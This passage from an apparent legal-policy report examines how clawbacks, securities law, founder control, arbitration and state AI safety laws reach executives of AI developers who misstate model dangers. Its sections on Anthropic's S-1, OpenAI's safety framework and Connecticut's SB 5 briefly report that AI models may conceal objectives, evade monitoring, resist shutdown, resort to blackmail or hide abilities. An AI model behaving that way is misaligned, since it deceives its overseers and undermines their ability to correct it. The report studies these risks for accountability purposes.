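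In May 2026 the SEC had also proposed letting newly listed companies of any size disclose less about executive pay for 60 months, instead of the current 12, according to EIN Presswire's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes*. If the SEC adopts both proposals, outsiders will find it harder to check what executives at newly listed AI developers earned and whether they repaid any of it.

### Why hidden dangers rarely trigger the federal rules

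A company can hide a lethal defect and still publish accurate accounts. When Boeing delivered a 737 MAX, the sale was real and the airline paid for it. The revenue Boeing recorded was therefore correct, whatever it had told the FAA about the MCAS software, and it remained correct after the truth about the software came out.

Hiding a safety risk can make a company's accounts wrong. Accounting standards require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, so a carmaker that hides a defect it will have to repair may be understating its costs. But a dangerous AI model that has not yet hurt anyone will rarely create a loss that an accountant could estimate.

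Even after a restatement, Rule 10D-1 does not cover some of the most important forms of pay. Many executives receive shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, after a certain number of years in the job. The rule excludes these shares if vesting depends only on time. One pay consultancy warned the SEC that this exclusion could encourage companies to grant more of them. Section 304 does cover them, but only for two executives and 12 months.

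Rule 10D-1 also excludes bonuses for operational results. Suppose a chief executive earns $1 million because every new model passed its safety tests, and it later emerges that her staff falsified the results. Safety tests are not a financial measure, so the rule would not require her to repay the bonus. The rule covers pay tied to the share price, but only to the extent that an accounting error inflated the price, so an executive whose shares rose because the company concealed a danger could keep the gain.

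### Recovery by contract and under bank rules

A company may adopt a broader policy than Rule 10D-1 requires. At Wells Fargo, employees had opened millions of accounts that customers might not have authorized, mainly to meet sales targets. The fees involved were too small for such a large bank to have to restate its financial statements, but its policies allowed the board to take back pay over conduct that seriously harmed the bank's reputation.

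In September 2016 Wells Fargo's board canceled $41 million of chief executive John Stumpf's unvested shares. The following April it took back another $28 million he had already received. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, lost about $67 million. These sums are far larger than most of the personal penalties described in earlier sections. However, the board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and senators had publicly questioned Stumpf, even though the Los Angeles Times had reported on the bank's sales pressure in 2013.

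Britain requires banks to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses. The bank can cancel the unpaid part on reasonable evidence of misbehavior or after a serious failure of risk management. Since 2015 banks have also had to be able to recover bonuses for years after paying them. In October 2025 regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four. The change should make British banks more attractive to recruits, but it leaves less unpaid bonus to cancel when misconduct takes a long time to emerge.

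Jes Staley of Barclays also lost far more in pay than in fines over the letter that misled the FCA. After the FCA announced its decision against him in October 2023, Barclays said he would lose £17.8 million in bonuses and share awards, roughly 16 times the fine a tribunal later set.

### Pay tied to safety and security

Other companies decide in advance that part of a bonus will depend on safety or security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's systems and read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft responded by tying a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses to their work on security, from July 2024. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year that had just ended, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79 million, mostly because of share awards.

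Microsoft's new pay formula rewards better security rather than honest reporting about it, so an executive could meet every security target while leaving an inaccurate public statement uncorrected. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate account of how the hackers got in. The company admitted this to the panel in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 2024.

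Boeing has tried both methods. Muilenburg left in December 2019 without severance pay but with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. The company later widened its clawback policy to cover executives who broke a law or company rule in a way that compromised product safety, or who negligently supervised someone else who did. In March 2024, two months after the panel blowout, Boeing told staff that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business, where financial results had previously determined 75%.

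### Whether clawbacks improve reporting

Many US companies adopted clawbacks before Rule 10D-1 required them. *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) compared changes in these companies' reporting with changes at similar companies that had not adopted clawbacks. After adoption, companies were less likely to report profits that only just met analysts' forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulation. Investors also reacted more strongly to their announced profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

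An earlier study by Lilian Chan and three colleagues covered 343 companies whose boards had introduced clawbacks by early 2010. According to a summary by HKUST (2012), a university in Hong Kong, introducing clawbacks was associated with fewer restatements and lower audit risk.

But restatements may fall even if clawbacks don't improve reporting. The finance professor David Denis pointed out in 2012 that managers may be more reluctant to admit an error if a restatement would cost them their bonuses. Companies that adopt clawbacks voluntarily may also have been improving their reporting anyway, and matching them with similar companies only partly corrects for this.

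Chan and her colleagues (2015) then compared adopters with similar companies again to see whether managers had found other ways to raise reported profits. After adoption, managers manipulated accounting estimates less, but made up for it by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending. Total earnings management did not fall. Profits and share prices improved for about three years, then the gains reversed.

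These policies were voluntary and usually required misconduct before pay could be taken back, so the results may not apply to Rule 10D-1. But the results suggest that a safety clawback, like a safety certificate, could lead executives to change which tests they run. The clawback would work better alongside a fixed list of tests that the company must run and report.

### A clawback for an AI developer

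An AI developer could write a clawback into its executives' contracts that does not depend on the accounts. The hardest choice is the trigger. "The model proved unsafe" would lead to the same disputes over standards as the risk certificate described earlier, and a board that depends on its chief executive would have little wish to resolve them against her. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could decide whether either of these events had occurred:

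- **False test statement:** The company claimed to have run a test on the released version of a model, but had not.
- **Unreported incident:** An incident of a kind listed in the contract occurred, and the company did not report it to the named authority by the deadline.

If a chief executive receives $10 million a year in shares and bonuses, and the company holds back 60% of each year's pay for seven years, she will eventually have $42 million at risk, ignoring changes in the share price. The deterrence formula from earlier used illustrative chances of 0.3 for detection, 0.5 for attribution and 0.2 for proof. If the company must prove that she personally lied, her expected loss is 0.03 × $42 million, or about $1.3 million. If a false statement is enough by itself, her expected loss is 0.3 × $42 million, or $12.6 million. Only the second rule would deter her from a lie worth $10 million to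 her.

The stronger version is also less fair, because it would take $42 million from an honest executive whose staff had deceived her. Under Rule 10D-1, an innocent executive gives back only money that she should not have received, but a company can't calculate an equivalent excess for a false safety statement. One compromise would be to cancel a quarter of the deferred pay for any false statement and the rest only if the executive knew it was false. With the same illustrative figures, a liar's expected loss would then be about $4.1 million, which is too little to deter the $10 million lie. The company would have to hold back more pay or improve detection to make up the difference.

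The *holding period* should be long enough for investigators to find the truth. Nearly four years passed between Boeing's November 2018 press release and the SEC's order against Muilenburg. A four-year holding period would have left the company little time to act after the order.

Harm could take much longer to appear, because even a very dangerous system can go years without an accident. This is another reason to require repayment for a false statement, which an auditor can discover within months. The contract should also automatically extend the period for taking back pay if an investigation is under way, so that an executive can't avoid repayment by delaying the investigation.

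Withholding pay is more practical than demanding its return, because the executive may have spent the money or moved abroad. California, where many AI developers are based, also restricts employers' ability to take back wages they have already paid. The company should also withhold shares that vest with time alone, and should be able to cancel them even after an executive leaves.

*Founders* need a separate rule because most of their wealth is usually in shares they received years ago, as at Anthropic. If a founder earns $1 million a year and owns $20 billion of shares, losing a year's pay would be equivalent to losing 0.005% of the value of his shares. A contract could place 2% of his shares, worth $400 million, with an independent trustee for seven years, and he would forfeit them if a trigger occurred. The company cannot impose this on shares he already owns, so he would have to agree.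 Investors have the most power to get his agreement before they provide new money. After a listing, the board could make his agreement a condition of a new share award.

The forfeited shares should go to an outside fund rather than back to the company. If the company canceled them, every remaining share would represent a slightly larger part of the business, so a founder who owned a fifth of the company would recover roughly a fifth of his loss.

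### Penalties for bad news

Any link between pay and safety can discourage people from reporting problems. If executives lose money whenever a test finds a dangerous ability, they have a reason to run less thorough tests or to classify the result as something else, and their subordinates have a reason to keep the result from them.

Pay based on safety statistics can also fail to reflect the most serious risks. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year and called it its best ever for safety, because its overall accident figures were good. A similar formula at an AI developer might reward executives for having few minor incidents while a much larger danger went unmeasured.

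A clawback partly avoids this problem if it penalizes hiding a result rather than obtaining one. An executive would keep her pay if she promptly reported that a model can help build a weapon, but would risk losing it if she concealed the finding. She might still prefer not to run the test unless it was on the list of required tests.

An executive who misses the deadline for reporting an incident has a new reason to stay silent, because reporting it late will trigger the clawback. The contract could reduce the penalty for executives who correct the record themselves, but if the reduction is too generous, they may wait to see whether anyone notices. The reduction should therefore shrink with each month of delay and disappear once an auditor or regulator has begun asking about the incident.

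## How far company and securities law reaches the leaders of AI developers

A chief executive's liability for misstating a model's dangers depends partly on whether the developer has listed its shares and partly on which state's company law governs the developer. The main US developers differ on both points.

| Developer | Liability for a registration statement (Section 11) | Signed certifications and mandatory clawback | Oversight duty |
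|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, listed November 2026 | Yes, for the November 2026 offering | Yes | Yes, under Delaware law |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed June 2026 | Yes, for the June 2026 offering | Yes | Under Texas law, which gives directors more protection |
| Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, long listed | Only for recent registered offerings, such as new bonds | Yes | Yes, under the law of each company's home state |
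| OpenAI, private | Not until a registration statement takes effect | No | Yes, under Delaware law |

Rule 10b-5 forbids securities fraud at all six companies. OpenAI's leaders could be liable for lying about a model to a fund that buys the company's private shares, as Elizabeth Holmes was for lying to Theranos's investors. Listing on a stock exchange adds duties that don't depend on fraud, but they mostly don't apply to what happened before the listing. Rule 10D-1, for example, covers only pay that executives receive while the company is listed.

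Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have the same disclosure duties as Anthropic, but a hidden danger in a model is less likely to be material to their investors. If Anthropic had to withdraw its newest Claude model for a month, its revenue would suffer badly. Alphabet could withdraw a Gemini model and still earn most of its money from advertising. Anthropic might therefore have to tell investors about a test result that Alphabet could lawfully leave out, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

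### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic published its registration statement, a Form S-1, on October 26, 2026. It filed three amendments before the SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, and trading began the next day. Liability under Section 11 depends on whether the statement was accurate when it took effect. If an incident in early November made an earlier passage misleading, the company had until November 18 to correct it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the required signatories.

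The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.34 billion. If the shares became worthless, buyers could recover at most roughly that amount under Section 11, not counting extra shares the underwriters may buy. Amodei held about 245 million shares in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so he could pay a far larger judgment than most executives. The seven co-founders sold shares worth nearly $2 billion in the offering, and investors who later alleged fraud could cite those sales as evidence of a motive for hiding bad news.

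Section 11 will still be of little use to many people who bought Anthropic's shares on the market. It doesn't compensate for any part of the price above $83. The first trade was at $111.50, and a buyer at that price who sold at $90 would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under Section 11. Claims also expire three years after the offering, even if the danger is still hidden.

Tracing shares to the offering will also be a problem. Companies usually stop insiders from selling for about six months after a listing, so at first nearly every share on the market is new. But Anthropic let employees and some directors and officers sell up to 315 million older shares from the first day. Even someone who bought on the market that day may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

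### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Risk factors fill about 94 pages of Anthropic's S-1. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its staff share this concern.

The more specific warnings are about misalignment, when a model acts against its developer's intentions. Claude models write much of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so misaligned models could undermine that research. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also describes warnings that models could resist shutdown or resort to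 blackmail, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them.

Anthropic said some dangers had already occurred. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that a few attempts succeeded. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI acting autonomously with unintended results.

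Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders would then bear the uninsured cost until the company ran out of money, and the victims would bear the rest.

### When a warning protects the signatories

These warnings protect the people who signed the S-1. An investor who has read that a model may conceal its objectives can hardly claim that Anthropic hid the risk. The judge in the SolarWinds case accepted similarly dire warnings. But they offer no protection if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility, as the rulings on Alphabet and Facebook showed.

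The warning that the ability to measure alignment "may decline" could mislead investors if, by November 18, Anthropic's researchers had already concluded that they could no longer measure the newest model's alignment reliably. Buyers would not have to prove that any signatory knew of this conclusion. A director who had questioned the researchers and heard nothing about the problem would probably have a due diligence defense, but one who had never asked would not. The warning about having too little time to evaluate new models could mislead investors in the same way if Anthropic had already cut an evaluation short to meet a release date.

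Anthropic also told investors that it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Under *Omnicare*, such a statement could mislead investors if the people making those decisions had not looked at the test results.

Candor also carries legal risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A person injured by a model could quote the S-1 to show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. Executives thus have a reason under securities law to describe a danger in detail, but the prospect of injury claims encourages them to say less.

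### Candid or reassuring

Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic's S-1 is. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic admits its safety work may fall behind, even as it seeks investors' money to build more autonomous AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, in order to sound like a normal company.

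The length of the risk section is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's candor, because companies going public commonly list every risk their lawyers can think of. The admissions about concealment and measurement are better evidence of candor, since they cast doubt on Anthropic's own safety tests. But Mowshowitz has a point about emphasis, because Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is much more alarming than a statement that AI "could" pose such a risk. Investors would struggle to sue over the difference because he had already made his estimate public.

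Chakravorti instead criticizes the S-1 for covering AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not to everyone else. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" to cover the risks to the public. An S-1 exists to inform investors, and the possibility that AI kills everyone barely affects which investments they choose because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's stock and bonds would then perform identically.

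### Founders' control of Anthropic

Shareholders who think a company's leaders have misled them can normally vote against its directors as well as sue, but such votes achieve little where the founders control the outcome. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, resisted for years when shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

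At Anthropic, a company called Founder LLC holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The seven co-founders are its members and decide by majority how to vote that share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can therefore outvote all the other shareholders. The arrangement begins to end only if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

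Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not its founders, elects a majority of the company's directors and can remove them. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They could dismiss directors who tolerated misreporting, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. But thezvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

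The Trust may also make derivative suits harder to bring. Directors chosen by independent trustees will often look impartial, and a court would then let the board decide whether Anthropic should sue its founders. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders therefore could not argue, as Boeing's did, that no committee was responsible for safety. They would probably have to prove that directors consciously ignored a warning.

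None of this stops the SEC, prosecutors or defrauded investors from bringing a case. The founders' voting power could expose them to liability, because Section 20(a) makes people who control a violator liable for its fraud. Founder LLC would find it hard to deny that it controls Anthropic, though a single founder with one vote in seven would have a better argument that he or she does not.

### SpaceX, Texas law and arbitration

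Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX than any one founder has over Anthropic. Before the listing he held 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes, according to Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights*, which summarizes a Reuters report. He is also chief executive, chief technology officer and chair of the board. The Texas Lawbook reports that in May 2026 the California pension fund CalPERS and the comptrollers of New York State and New York City objected to his holding all three posts and to restrictions on removing him.

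SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas changed its law in 2025 to protect the leaders of listed companies. Shareholders who sue them must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A company may also bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares, whereas in Delaware a shareholder with a single share can bring one. SpaceX has adopted the 3% threshold, which was worth roughly $52 billion at the valuation reported before its listing, according to Amuse on X's *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*.

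The 3% threshold does not apply to investors who sue over their own losses, but SpaceX has restricted those claims too. For decades the SEC in practice kept companies from going public if they forced shareholders into arbitration, where private arbitrators rather than a court decide the dispute. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer block a registration statement for that reason, as Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* explains. SpaceX then became the first major company to adopt mandatory arbitration in its bylaws in an initial public offering, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026).

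SpaceX's bylaws send internal disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court has no jurisdiction. Only federal courts can hear claims under Rule 10b-5, so those claims would presumably go to arbitration. *The Three Layer Cake*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that SpaceX's S-1 called the law on applying such clauses to federal securities claims "unsettled". Shareholders also give up jury trials and class actions against the company, its directors, officers and controlling shareholders, and the banks that handled the offering, according to Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters.

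The ban on class actions probably matters most. Suppose SpaceX's executives hid a danger, 100,000 investors each lost $5,000 as a result, and proving the case would cost $3 million. Together the investors could claim $500 million, but none of them would spend $3 million alone to recover $5,000.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes SpaceX's arbitration procedure as a copy of federal securities litigation with the class action removed. A pension fund that had lost $200 million could still afford to bring a claim, but Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* argues that the cost would deter even large institutions. Deminor funds investors' lawsuits, so it has an interest in the question. Its article also points out that SpaceX may ask to combine separate claims, while shareholders may not.

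Defenders of SpaceX's arbitration rules regard shareholder class actions as parasitic. Companies and insurers pay most of the settlements, so blocking class actions only slightly reduces the financial threat to executives. It may do more to keep misconduct secret, because arbitration is private. Boeing's shareholders made its directors' emails and minutes public by suing in court. The SEC and prosecutors can still investigate SpaceX and publish what they find.

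Anthropic probably could not adopt the same rules, because Delaware amended its company law in 2025 to require that shareholders be able to bring such claims in at least one court in the state.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

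Under Delaware law, this duty gives directors no obligations to the people the company affects, so those people cannot enforce it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. At a private company they need 2% of the shares, but at a listed company they need only $2 million worth if that is less. Listing therefore cut the threshold at Anthropic from about $22 billion worth of shares to $2 million, or roughly 24,100 shares at the offering price.

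A shareholder who meets the threshold will still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed, free of personal interest and one that someone of sound judgment could have approved. A board that released a model without asking for the safety results would have trouble showing that its decision was informed. Even then, failing to strike the right balance is not bad faith unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise, so directors would usually owe no damages if the charter contains an exculpation clause.

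Public benefit corporations must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have served the public benefit. Chakravorti observes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results, which makes them hard to prove false. A report that claimed specific test results would be easier to check, and a director who knowingly falsified such a report could face a fraud claim from investors.

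### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety. A nonprofit foundation controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for commitments. Under those commitments, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also order safeguards or stop the release of a model.

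The agreement could make it harder for OpenAI's leaders to justify releasing a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But it binds OpenAI and sets no fine or ban for a director who disregards it. It also depends on the company's staff giving the committee accurate test results.

OpenAI may try to change these terms before it goes public. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. If the attorneys general relaxed the safety rule and OpenAI then went public, its leaders would take on new liability to investors and would no longer have a duty to put safety ahead of profit.

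## AI safety laws, lawsuits and bills aimed at executives

California, New York and the European Union all have AI safety laws that prohibit some kinds of safety misreporting, but the penalties fall on the developer, not its executives. Florida has instead sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, mostly under consumer-protection and injury law that long predates chatbots. Members of Congress have proposed prison terms for AI executives who build forbidden systems, but not for lying about dangerous ones.

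### What the new laws prohibit

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers and have similar terms. The EU AI Act covers many kinds of AI, but the column below describes only its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
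| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| False statements covered | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether it follows its safety framework | Materially false or misleading statements, including in reports to the state | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the regulator's requests |
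| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for executives | None | None | None |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The amendment also brought the law closer to California's by defining a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or that make false statements,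 according to New York Law Journal (2025). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write more detailed rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois has also enacted a law for frontier developers, SB 315.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $300 million, but the rule on misleading information covers only what a developer tells the regulator. A false claim in an interview or advertisement could be punished only under some other law.

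An executive also risks less by lying to a state agency than to a federal one. Section 1001, the federal false-statement offense, applies only to federal matters. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If an executive falsified a summary, the company could owe up to $1 million, but SB 53 has no penalty for the executive.

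### SB 53's exception for good faith

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for depressed teenagers, even if the chatbot harms many of them in separate incidents.

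The ban on misleading statements does not apply to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false. If he relied on thorough tests by his staff, the exception would probably protect the company. If he sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the model, he spoke in good faith, but the statement was hardly reasonable. California therefore has less to prove than an investor suing for fraud, who must show knowledge or recklessness.

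SB 53 does not specify who must prove that a statement was reasonable. Lawmakers added the exception for reasonable statements in late amendments, which also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Some people worry that the ban will make developers say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that companies are safest if they avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and on their websites, especially if their views are unpopular. SB 53 partly prevents this because large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. But the law does not require executives to discuss risk anywhere else, and a cautious lawyer would want to delete an honest estimate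 of the chance of disaster. The exception for reasonable statements should protect such an estimate, but a lawyer could still advise silence before any court has confirmed this.

The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but its penalties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas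 Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified its intention in the report it published with the model. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the same documents ambiguous.

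SB 53 treats failing to follow a safety framework and making false statements about compliance as separate violations, but this dispute conflates them. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework, it broke the law even if it honestly misread the wording, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. Its claim to be "confident in our compliance" was true if it followed the framework, so the exception would matter only if OpenAI had broken the framework but had a reasonable argument that it hadn't. In that case, the company could owe a penalty for the release but not for defending it.

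The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the accusation remained an outside group's reading of a company document. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety plan and change it as needed. Developers also have a reason to write vague plans, because they can be sued for breaking them.

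### State reports as evidence against executives

The state laws may affect executives more through the evidence they create than through their penalties. Pao and colleagues point out that developers must now describe the same risks to regulators, customers and investors, often in different words, and that comparing the documents may reveal contradictions. In the Cruise case, such a comparison was enough for a judge to let investors' claims proceed.

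Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. Suppose a summary includes a report from three researchers who believe the company's newest model has learned to evade monitoring, and a month later the chief executive tells investors that monitoring works well. Investors would still need to prove that he read the summary and that the researchers had good grounds for their belief, but he could no longer claim that no warning had been sent to him.

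Investors may struggle to obtain this evidence in time. California exempts reports of incidents and of risks from internal use from public-records requests, and investors usually have to plead fraud in detail before they can demand a company's documents. Federal agencies are better placed because SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government. Federal investigators could then compare a developer's report with what its executives told the market.

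### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Altman in state court. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten claims, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI assured families that ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence, and could cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers.

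Florida names Altman as a defendant in nine of its ten claims. The exception is fraudulent misrepresentation, which concerns statements such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", from OpenAI's LinkedIn account. But Florida does accuse Altman of deceptive practices under its consumer-protection law, partly over the claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

Florida argues that Altman is *personally responsible* because he directed the product and its safety policies himself. Its most specific example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a competing model, moved its own launch to the day before Google's, and evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of several months. Florida alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them". It also alleges that in December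 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but that when the board asked for proof, it found that the panel had not approved some of them.

These remain allegations, and Florida took many of them from press reports, including an article in *The New Yorker*. To hold Altman liable for deceiving the public, the state will have to connect him to assurances that the public saw. Shortening a safety test may be negligent, but it is not a false statement. Falsely telling directors that an approval had been given would be misreporting, but to OpenAI's board and not to consumers in Florida.

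The standard of fault is lower than for securities fraud. A violation of Florida's consumer-protection law counts as "willful" if the defendant should have known that the conduct was deceptive, and the maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta, which led to a penalty of $375 million at $5,000 each. At Florida's maximum rate, the same number of violations would cost $750 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single false statement about a catastrophe.

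Altman's first defense may be that Florida courts lack personal jurisdiction over him. He lives in California, and his lawyers have reserved the right to make this argument. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court accepted a similar argument, holding that an out-of-state chief executive could not be sued in Florida merely for work he had done for his company elsewhere. Courts make an exception for executives accused of fraud or other intentional misconduct, so Florida's decision to leave Altman out of the fraud claim may help his defense.

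Altman could also argue that running a company is not the same as taking part in its wrongs. In November 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Mark Zuckerberg personally in 25 lawsuits over social media's harm to children, finding that his control over Meta was not enough to hold him liable without specific evidence of what he had done. Florida tries to supply such detail about Altman in its account of the GPT-4o launch.

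A dispute over which court should hear the case took up its first months. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. Florida wants the order to bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court agrees, Altman could be fined or jailed for contempt of court if he knowingly disobeyed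 it. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* appeared. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and was willing to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules.

Other states could follow. Tom's Hardware reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena in June, although none of them had sued when it published the article.

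### The criminal investigation and the FTC

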